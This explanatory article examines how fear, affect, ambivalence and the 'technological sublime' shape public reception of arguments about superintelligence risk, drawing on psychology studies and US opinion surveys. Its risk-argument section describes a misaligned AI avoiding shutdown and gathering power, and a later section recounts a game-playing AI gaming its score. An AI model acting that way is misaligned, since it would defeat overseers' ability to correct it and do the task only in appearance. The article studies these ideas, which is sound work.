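# Emotional responses to superintelligence and how they affect the reception of arguments about its risks

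## Superintelligence, the argument for risk, and how feelings enter judgements of danger

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, including scientific research, planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system roughly as capable as humans at most kinds of mental work. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) defines another related term, the technological singularity, as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes self-improving.

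People disagree sharply about whether anyone should build a superintelligence, and some are both drawn to the idea and frightened by it. Much of the fear is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss would include a world in which humans survived but never again had a say in their own future. "Worriers" is a neutral word for people who think the existential risk from AI is serious.

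### The risk argument

Worriers differ over details, but most of them reason in something like five steps:

1. Companies are building AI systems that can do more and more kinds of mental work, and some of these companies name superintelligence as their goal. No known law of nature rules it out.
2. Developers do not write out the behaviour of such a system line by line. They train it, and nobody has a reliable way to give a system exactly the aims its developers intend, or to check which aims it has ended up with.
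3. A system whose aims differed from human ones would have reason to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any aim.
4. If the system far exceeded humans in planning, persuasion and engineering, humans could probably neither stop it nor correct it.
5. Competition between companies and between states pushes developers to go ahead before anyone has solved the problem in step 2. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

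None of the steps in the argument requires the machine to hate people or be conscious. No superintelligence has ever existed, so listeners cannot check the conclusion against a record of past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. They can judge it only by the reasoning itself, their trust in whoever presents it, and their feelings.

### Emotion, mood and attitude

An emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, such as fear of a dog. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. An attitude is a tendency to judge something positively or negatively, and it can persist for years even in someone who feels little from day to day. Psychologists of risk also use the broader word "affect". *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines it as a quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person may feel, consciously or not, and that marks a thing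 as good or bad.

Coelho and colleagues asked 159 Americans about their fear of the singularity, their general feelings about it and their attitude to AI. People with more fear had somewhat less favourable attitudes (a correlation of −0.30, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), while general feelings tracked attitudes more closely (0.57). The fear scale mixes emotion with belief, a recurring problem in this field. One item states that the respondent is concerned that AI will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable, and a timid person who thinks this impossible will disagree with it.

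*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people judge technologies, separates integral affect, which is caused by the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which comes from something else. Incidental affect can shift judgements of danger a good deal. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a review of the psychology of risk, describes an experiment in which people who had read sad newspaper articles gave higher estimates for various causes of death, including floods and disease, than people who had read happy ones. The effect shrinks or disappears when people realise that the feeling came from something irrelevant. Someone who meets the risk argument after an hour of war news may therefore find it more convincing than they would on a good day, and may not know why.

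### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic helped develop the standard method for studying what makes a danger seem large. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) presented it as a way to understand and anticipate public responses to hazards. Respondents rate many hazards for riskiness and for other qualities, such as how controllable, deadly and new each one is. Researchers then average the ratings and look for a few dimensions that account for most of the differences between hazards.

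This work produced two dimensions. Dread risk combines a perceived lack of control, feelings of dread and the potential for catastrophe. Unknown risk covers hazards that seem unobservable, unfamiliar or new, or whose harm seems delayed. Both differ from probability multiplied by damage, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite work in which such qualities helped to explain risk ratings even after researchers had accounted for probabilities and outcomes.

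Superintelligence, as people who worry about it describe it, is near the extreme on both dimensions. It is new, no individual can control it, and it might kill everyone at once. People who accept this description should rate the danger as very high, and a low probability should reassure them less than a statistician might expect.

The dread part of this prediction is better supported than the unfamiliarity part. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine such qualities. A single dimension, made up largely of dread and deadliness, correlated at 0.82 with overall ratings of risk. Unfamiliarity was not clearly separate from dread, since newness and being unknown to those exposed were associated with this dimension at least as strongly as with a second one.

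These ratings have two limits when applied to AI. They are averages, so they show which hazards a population thinks worse but not which individuals worry. Also, the dread question in the survey by Hussain and colleagues is about whether "individuals" can reason calmly about a risk or have great dread of it, so a respondent who feels calm can still answer "great dread".

### The affect heuristic

Actual risk and benefit tend to rise together, because societies seldom tolerate things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to think that the things they find useful are also safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a study of how lay people and academic experts see AI, notes this inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in fields from gene technology to nuclear energy.

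Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attributed the pattern to a mental shortcut in which people derive both judgements from an overall good-or-bad impression of the thing. If so, time pressure should strengthen the pattern, since it leaves less time for analysis. The researchers had 54 students in Western Australia rate 23 hazards, some with no time limit and others with about five seconds per item. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The difference was much larger for some items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation across students was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

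In a second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon read texts that each covered only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. A short text on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits. Across all the texts, the targeted judgement changed in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts, and in 45% of those the other judgement also changed as predicted.

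Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and again found the inverse relation, except that people did not think a technology riskier after reading that it had few benefits. They also point out that neither version shows that affect links the two judgements. People might instead reason their way to a single net verdict and use it to answer both questions.

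Whatever the mechanism, a general impression can influence judgements of superintelligence unusually strongly, because there is no safety record to weigh. A person who likes the AI tools she already uses will probably be inclined to discount the risk argument before examining it. A person persuaded by the argument will probably begin to doubt the promised benefits too. But the argument attributes the danger to the same capability that would bring the benefits, so a listener who followed it closely instead of relying on a general impression would have grounds to rate both as very large.

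### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish anticipatory emotion, which a person feels when facing a risk, from anticipated emotion, such as the regret a gambler expects to feel after losing. On their account, people evaluate a risk by thinking, mainly about how likely and how bad the outcome is, and also react to it with anticipatory emotions such as fear and worry. The evaluation and the emotion influence each other but have partly different causes, and when they conflict, people often act on the emotion.

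Fear depends surprisingly little on probability. In one experiment that the review describes, participants said what they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a brief, painful electric shock. To avoid the loss, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid the shock, they would pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, so the mere possibility of a shock accounted for most of the amount.

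Vivid dangers provoke fear more readily. People offered more for flight insurance against death from terrorist acts than for insurance against death from all causes, even though the latter included terrorism. Fear is also stronger when a danger is close in time. Participants who expected a shock in one minute were more anxious than those who expected it in twelve. Fear also depends on personal experience and perhaps on evolution, which seems to have prepared humans to fear snakes and heights but not cars or cigarettes. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that global warming may evoke too little fear for these reasons. Policy makers can be convinced that the evidence calls for sacrifices while the public lacks the fear needed to support them.

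People have no agreed picture of a superintelligence, no date for its arrival and no memory of an earlier one. On this account, a person could put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and feel very little. Once a film or story had supplied an image, their fear could rise sharply without any change in their estimate, and learning that the chance was 2% rather than 20% would do little to calm them. This is extrapolation from findings about shocks, floods and insurance, but it suggests how Slovic's findings and those of Loewenstein and colleagues can both hold for the same danger, since people may rate superintelligence as dreadful on a questionnaire without dreading it.

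### Stages of reception

An audience's reception of a claim about risk can be split into stages: people attend to the claim, believe it, rate the risk, support a policy, and act. Rating the risk means judging how likely and how severe the harm is. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* recounts how several influential theories of health behaviour came to treat that judgement as distinct from fear.

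A message can succeed at one stage and fail at another because the stages have different requirements. Attention may need only a striking headline. Belief depends on the reasons given and on trust in the speaker. Support for a policy requires some confidence that it would work, and action takes time or money that people also need for other concerns. Flood insurance, for example, remains hard to sell even with heavy subsidies. People also don't always go through the stages in order. Someone may support strict rules for AI because of jobs, without believing any of the claims about extinction.

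Fear can even make people more likely to take one precaution and less likely to take another. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1960s study in which visitors to a state fair watched films about smoking and lung cancer that were designed to arouse high, medium or low fear. Viewers of the more frightening films were less willing to have a chest X-ray, but the high-fear group cut down on smoking more than the other two groups.

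Studies of opinion about AI often blur these stages. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 items and found that writers often treat perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust as interchangeable, though acceptance, for example, means willingness to use a system. They also found that AGI was almost absent from the empirical work. A headline that the public "accepts AI" may rest on a question about medical software, in which case it is almost no evidence of how people receive the risk argument.

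### How to read a survey experiment

Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments. An ordinary survey shows which answers go together, which is only weak evidence about causes. Coelho and colleagues found that people who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI, but in their statistical model, which also included general feelings, the total effect of fear on attitudes was positive. They questioned 159 people once, so their data cannot show how frightening those people would have affected their attitudes.

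In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, so that the groups differ at the start only by chance. One group might read a warning about superintelligence, while a control group reads a neutral text or nothing. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning is the likely cause.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. This design can show that opinions shifted, but without a control group it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of answering the same questions twice or guessing what the organisers hoped to hear. People who attend a talk on AI risk are also not representative of the public.

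Researchers use a manipulation check to test whether a treatment had its intended effect. Finucane and colleagues confirmed that students under time pressure answered faster, taking about 101 seconds to complete the risk ratings, compared with 127 seconds for students who were not under time pressure. If a text meant to frighten readers fails to do so, a null result is not evidence about the effects of fear. Even if the text does frighten them, they may be persuaded by the new information that a frightening account of AI usually contains, rather than by fear.

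The outcome needs the same scrutiny, because most survey experiments measure what people say they would do. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, an experiment on using AI for health advice, measured "behavioural intention" by asking about future use. People can abandon their intentions when the time comes to act. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study that offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine volunteered, but six backed out on the day, and none of the 49 who had declined changed their minds.

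In a second version, half of the students first watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining*. As intended, the clip made them more afraid of telling the joke, and they rated their fear at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.1 in the control group. This fear was incidental, since the film had nothing to do with jokes. Only 6% of those who saw the clip agreed to tell the joke, compared with 33% of the controls. On the day, the figures fell to 0% and 13%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 62 students. Measuring only intentions would have shown a large effect of fear, but not how few of the students who agreed went through with it in either group.

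## Enthusiasm and dread in the same people

Ambivalence means having strong positive and strong negative feelings about one thing at the same time. Several other states of opinion resemble it.

An ambivalent person feels both enthusiasm and dread about superintelligence, even if she has no doubt about what it would do. A biologist could be certain that a superintelligence would cure most diseases and leave her with no work worth doing, and feel both joy and grief about it. Three other cases can look similar. In a divided public, some people are enthusiastic and others are frightened, so the average looks mixed although nobody's own feelings are. An indifferent person feels very little, but may still report that her hopes and fears are about equal. Someone with a conditional view thinks that superintelligence would be wonderful if it went well and terrible if it did not, but people can hold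 that belief about outcomes calmly, as a homeowner can believe that a fire would be a disaster without feeling afraid.

People also feel differently about different things called AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from New Mexico, who thinks AI is "wonderful for certain applications" but expects people to overuse it and become lazy. Her opinion of AI is mixed, but she might not have mixed feelings about any single use of it, and she does not mention superintelligence.

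### The Griffin index

To measure ambivalence, researchers can ask about positive and negative feelings separately and then combine the answers. A common formula for this is the Griffin index:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of a person's positive feelings and N the strength of their negative feelings, each on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). The formula takes the average of the two and subtracts the gap between them, because someone with a large gap clearly leans to one side. On this scale the index runs from −2 to 7.

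| Person | P | N | Average | Gap | Index | "More concerned or more excited?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Equally |
| Indifferent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Equally |
| Enthusiast | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 | More excited |

The index depends mostly on the weaker feeling. An extra point on the weaker feeling raises the index by 1.5, while an extra point on the stronger one lowers it by 0.5. People with different feelings can get the same score. Someone with moderately strong hopes and some fear (5 and 3) scores 2, the same as the indifferent person in the table, so researchers should report P and N as well.

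Researchers also have to calculate the index for each person before averaging it. Suppose half of a population has P = 7 and N = 1, and the other half has P = 1 and N = 7. Each person's index is −2. But P and N both average 4, and an index calculated from those averages would be 4, which wrongly suggests a fairly ambivalent population.

Asking whether people are more concerned or more excited can't replace these ratings, because the answer shows only which feeling is stronger. People who are torn and people who are indifferent both answer "equally". The question also fails to identify ambivalent people who lean slightly to one side. Someone who scores 5 for excitement and 7 for concern has an index of 4 but will answer "more concerned", as will someone who scores 1 and 3, whose index is 0.

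### Concern and excitement in the United States

Pew Research Center uses a question of this kind in the best-known series of surveys on Americans' feelings about AI. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents said whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. For the latest survey, Pew polled 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

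| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 survey used a longer question, explaining that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech. This probably made little difference, since answers to the shorter question in 2022 were almost the same. Answers changed most between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The wording stayed the same over those months, so the change probably reflects a real shift in opinion. The share of people who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, and the share who felt more excited fell by five, which suggests that much of the new concern came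 from the first group.

The totals have hardly moved since then, partly because changes among younger and older adults have cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that from 2023 to 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Figures for single age groups are less precise than the totals, but changes of this size are unlikely to be noise.

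Some of the 37% who answered "equally" in 2026 may hardly care, and some of the 52% who were more concerned may also be very excited, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how many Americans are ambivalent. The question is about AI in daily life, so respondents may have been thinking of chatbots or automated customer service.

Greater use of AI has not made Americans as a whole less concerned. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Yet more people expected AI to have a negative effect than a positive one, both on society and on themselves. Many people evidently use a technology they expect to do harm. Some may be ambivalent about it, and others may just need it for work.

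Comparing Pew's survey with another gives a rough idea of how often judgements and feelings differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought the reverse. The first figure is close to Pew's 52%, but the second is far above Pew's 9%. If both surveys describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans expect AI to do more good than harm in their lives but are not more excited than concerned about it. Timing is unlikely to explain the gap, because Quinnipiac's result had changed little since March. Many people in this group may well be ambivalent, although some may find AI useful without being excited by it.

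### Hopes and fears asked about separately

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) collected hopes and fears as separate answers, which is necessary for studying ambivalence. They built an interactive website and recruited 330 Americans to use it, matching the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. They then compared the answers with the views of the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI.

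The public feared that AI would get out of control and saw only a few benefits. The influential people saw many potential benefits and, when they discussed dangers, tended to emphasise regulation. On this evidence, people close to the technology are more likely than the public to have both high hopes and serious fears. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers took the influential people's views from magazine interviews about their achievements, in which almost anyone would mention benefits. The study was also published in April 2025, so it cannot reflect events in 2026.

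Chapman University regularly surveys Americans about what they fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* describes the spring 2026 results, in which fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year, while AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. These ranks compare AI with the other fears on the list but don't measure how many people fear it or how strongly, and a rank can change because some other fear has faded.

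In the same survey, people were more hopeful than afraid about clean energy and medical advances that help people live longer, and more afraid than hopeful about employers monitoring staff and people forming romantic relationships with AI. Companies that want to build superintelligence often promise medical advances, so someone could fear AI and also strongly want what its developers say it will produce. A survey with questions only about "AI" would miss that desire.

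### Questions about human survival

In September 2026, when the news was unusually alarming, several organisations asked Americans whether AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) recounts in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that a researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down.

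Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults about the size of the risk in an online survey for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

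These questions measure different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could consistently choose "very small" in one survey and "very concerned" in the other, because the loss would be so great. The total was 73% for Quinnipiac and 63% for Politico, but this gap may come from missing answers rather than from the different questions. Politico's percentages leave about 15% of respondents unaccounted for, who presumably did not know, compared with 2% for Quinnipiac. Among those who gave an answer, the share is about 74% in both surveys. The match may be a coincidence, but the ten-point gap is not evidence that concern grew during the second half of September.

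Some reports made the Politico result sound stronger or broader than it was. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's description of the 63% as people who say AI "could destroy humanity one day". Many people who think the risk is very small would agree with that too. Landymore's headline calls the majority "terrified", though a person can rate a risk as moderate without feeling any fear. Reports also differ on what the 17% believe. The Blaze says they believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore says they are almost certain that it could, which is a much weaker belief.

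Surveys also found that people worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar pattern in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The risk argument is mainly about AI acting on its own, so someone who worries about AI does not necessarily accept the argument.

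YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the clearest sign that opinion about extinction has changed. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. Alarming news alone would probably affect both groups, so politics may explain some of the change. The Politico survey asked a different question and found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters seeing at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's.

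### Stopping, pausing and slowing down

Surveys about the pace of AI development appear to contradict each other. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Politico survey, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% did not know. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Ortutay and Sanders, of the Associated Press, report that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the speed "about right" and 8% "too slow". The figures are from an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

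The surveys appeared within a few weeks of one another, so most of the differences probably come from the wording. As reported, the Politico survey let people choose between pausing and continuing but not slowing down, so some of the 48% would probably have chosen "slow down" if Quinnipiac had called them. The Politico options also included reasons. According to Landymore, the option to pause mentioned how advanced AI had become, and the option to continue mentioned its potential benefits. Stopping until someone can evaluate safety is temporary, so 30% can support it even if very few want to stop AI "completely". The AP-NORC question did not ask people to choose a policy.

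It is also unclear whether the alarming news in September was why a majority answered "too fast". Pew had already found in February that most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, though the questions were not identical, so a modest rise since then could have gone unnoticed.

Slowing down is the obvious choice for someone who is both enthusiastic and afraid. A CBS News poll gives some support for this reading, since most respondents thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and most thought that the United States had to develop it faster than China, but they also worried about harm. However, an indifferent person may choose to slow down because the middle option seems reasonable, and someone with a conditional view may choose it to allow more time for safety research. Wanting to develop AI faster than China also need not reflect enthusiasm, because someone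 may want her own country to have superintelligence first out of dread.

Separate ratings of hope and fear, and a question about pace, would show which of these groups prefers to slow down. Without them, the surveys support only the conclusion that most Americans see dangers in AI, many also see benefits, and few want to give it up altogether.

### How people in the industry describe their feelings

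Strong feelings of both kinds are easier to find in the writing of people who build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his own at some length in "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025).

Clark calls himself a "true technology optimist", which is partly a forecast. In his terms, optimists expect that people can build AGI and that it may arrive soon, while pessimists think it is impossible. Someone could be an optimist in this sense and feel only horror. Clark is also optimistic in the ordinary sense, since he expects that people can get AI systems to work with them and for them, although he thinks success is uncertain. Yet he writes that he is "deeply afraid", because AI systems develop more complicated goals as they become more capable, and they behave strangely when these goals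 do not quite match what people want. Another reason is that he can see a path to AI systems that design their own successors.

One story in the talk shows delight and worry about the same thing. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI system they had been training to play a boat-racing game. The system's goal was a high score, and it learned to collect points by driving in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. Amodei said he loved the boat because it explained the safety problem, and Clark loved it too. It was a funny, harmless example of the failure Clark fears in much more powerful systems.

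Clark told his audience that "we all feel anxious! And excited! And worried!" and that people should admit it. He noted that people at the conference had talked little about feelings, so this was his impression rather than something he had learned by asking them.

In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) published a lecture he had given at the University of Oxford. He feels "a sense of vertigo" when he looks at a chart of rising AI test scores, because he knows something about what lies behind it. He thinks there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone, but also that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He had a "thrilling feeling of discovery" when an AI system read a few hundred papers and made him 20 new charts. In May 2025 he had talked to an AI system about his stress over the stakes of AI development. Clark would presumably score high on both scales of the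 Griffin index.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a less personal account in a long post on X on 22 November 2026. Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI system Claude. According to The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, the proof had passed several computer-based checks, and Wang described the AI system as an "alien mind" that humans do not understand.

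*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang called the proof potentially the greatest intellectual accomplishment in human history. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where scientists developed the atomic bomb, also said that many physicists would consider the bomb's discovery "a homework problem" by comparison, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

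The benefits and dangers that Wang describes have the same source. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as expecting AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in almost every field, possibly at a pace "beyond what humans can understand or monitor". He finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field, or of an AI that improved itself without limits. He strongly believes a good future is possible, but thinks it would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

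Wang's view is mainly conditional. He predicts great benefits and great dangers and names a condition for getting the benefits, but he writes little about how he feels. His post is therefore weaker evidence of ambivalence than Clark's talk, even though its forecasts are at least as dramatic. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who agreed with the thrust of the post but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop. In a second post, Wang wrote that he was proud of Meta's safety work, including delaying the launch of its Muse model by several months.

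Excitement can also give way to a more serious feeling. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague at the company saw early signs that they could train AI models to reason. They stayed at the office, thinking less about the "incredible" test scores and products to come than about the "sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. The word "sobering" suggests seriousness more than dread.

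All three men wrote for the public and work for companies that sell AI, so they had professional reasons to present themselves as both excited and responsible. Their texts show that some people in the industry feel both enthusiasm and dread, or at least think both worth expressing, but not how common this is among the thousands of less prominent people who do similar work.

### The technological sublime

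Scholars of culture described this combination of feelings long before chatbots. Goode's *Life, but not as we know it* (2018) connects popular stories about AI with the "technological sublime", a term he takes from the historian David Nye. It means the excitement, awe and even reverence, but also the intense fear, that a powerful new technology inspires. Goode also cites Vincent Mosco's related idea of a "digital sublime".

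In the 18th century, philosophers used the concept of the sublime mostly for the effect of things in nature, such as storms and high mountains, that seem to overwhelm the observer. On this view, awe and fear are parts of one response to great power, so Clark's vertigo and his thrill would be parts of a single attitude.

Clark's and Wang's language fits this description well. Both write about something vast that humans do not fully understand, and both are impressed by it for some of the same reasons that they fear it. But the concept is only a new label unless it leads to predictions that other accounts don't make.

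One such prediction is that awe and fear should rise and fall together, because both depend on how powerful the technology seems. The affect heuristic suggests the opposite, since a person who came to see AI as more dangerous would also come to see it as less beneficial. Pew's figures cannot decide between them, because its question compared excitement with concern instead of measuring each one. From 2021 to 2026 the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned fell by half while the share who were more concerned rose, which seems to favour the affect heuristic. But a person who felt both equally would still have answered "equally" if both feelings had doubled. Only separate ratings could show whether the two rise together.

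The concept also fits film audiences better than people who worry about AI. Edmund Burke, one of the philosophers who developed it, thought that terror could be delightful only when the danger did not press too close. Film audiences have that distance, and Goode, who discusses *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, notes that fiction can help people contain the unsettling side of AI within entertainment. Worriers think that they and their families are in danger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, also brought up *The Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, a fear that involves little awe.

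Goode thinks awe and fear only partly explain the power of these stories, and adds the uncanny, the discomfort people feel about things that seem neither quite alive nor quite lifeless. The uncanny fits some of Clark's images better than the sublime does. Clark compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He also imagines a factory in which a new hammer announces that it is a hammer, which is creepy but not vast or overwhelming.

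Grba (2025) offers a more hostile explanation in *Insidious Imaginaries*, arguing that the concept of superintelligence is so vague that it allows unfounded claims of every kind, from "cataclysmic alarmism" to "deistic techno-utopianism", and that much of their content comes from science fiction and religious longing. Grba attributes their emotional force to a "love-hate relationship with technoscience". If this is right, people feel so strongly about superintelligence because the concept is too vague to limit what they imagine.

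Grba's account doesn't easily explain what Clark writes about particular systems, such as the boat or the software that made his charts. It works better for claims about a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field, since nobody can say what that would be like. To help decide between the two explanations, researchers could describe the same very powerful AI vaguely to one group and in precise technical detail to another, then ask both groups to rate their awe and fear. If vagueness causes these feelings, both should be weaker in the group given the detailed description, but if they are a response to the AI's power, both should remain strong.

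## Accepting the argument without feeling afraid

Some people accept the risk argument and feel very little about it. The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris described this reaction in a TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He told his audience that he would describe a scenario he thought both terrifying and likely, and that most of them would find it "kind of cool". He said that people seem unable to summon a fitting emotional response to the danger, and added: "I am unable to marshal this response, and I'm giving this talk."

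To show that fear was missing, Harris compared AI with a global famine. He argued that if he had convinced his listeners their descendants would probably go hungry, they would not have enjoyed the talk. He also borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which aliens send a message that they will arrive in 50 years. Harris thought people would feel more urgency about the aliens than they do about AI.

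Both comparisons are thought experiments, and each changes several things at once. A message from aliens would be direct evidence and would include a date, while the risk argument is a chain of reasoning that a listener can doubt at any step. The famine comparison also differs because most people have seen pictures of famine. Harris's report about himself is better evidence, because he accepts the argument and has nothing obvious to gain from admitting that it leaves him unmoved.

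### Why the danger may not feel frightening

One explanation is that people have nothing to picture. The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* compares the risk argument to household gas, which has no smell until someone adds a scent to warn of leaks. Its author points out that people can frighten themselves by imagining a lion running at them, but have no similar image of a superintelligence. People who talk about losing their jobs to AI show the sadness and anger that the author would expect. This fits the explanation, since people know roughly what losing a job is like.

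The danger also has no precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known worriers, draws on research about floods to explain why this matters in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so residents take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Since humanity has never gone extinct, Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of extinction. This explains low estimates, but Harris's estimate was already high.

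Science fiction may have made the subject entertaining. Harris said that famine isn't fun but "death by science fiction" is, and Yudkowsky adds that in films the world is usually saved. A commenter on the forum post suggested imagining a disaster film that stops before the rescue and leaves a dead planet. The author replied that picturing the end did little without a clear idea of the superintelligence that caused it, so for the author, at least, happy endings were not the main obstacle.

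People may also accept the argument without feeling afraid because feelings don't grow with the number of lives at stake, which psychologists call scope neglect. Yudkowsky describes a study in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised what people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The most widely accepted explanation is that people react to a mental image, such as one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which doesn't change with the number of birds.

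Yudkowsky suspects that the idea of extinction also triggers a different way of thinking. People who would never hurt a child hear about the risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

Scope neglect could explain why the death of everyone feels hardly worse than the death of a million people, but not why extinction would feel less frightening than a serious diagnosis, since extinction would include the listener's own death and her family's. Scope neglect also doesn't always make people too calm. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* notes that insensitivity to scale can lead people to overestimate or underestimate such risks.

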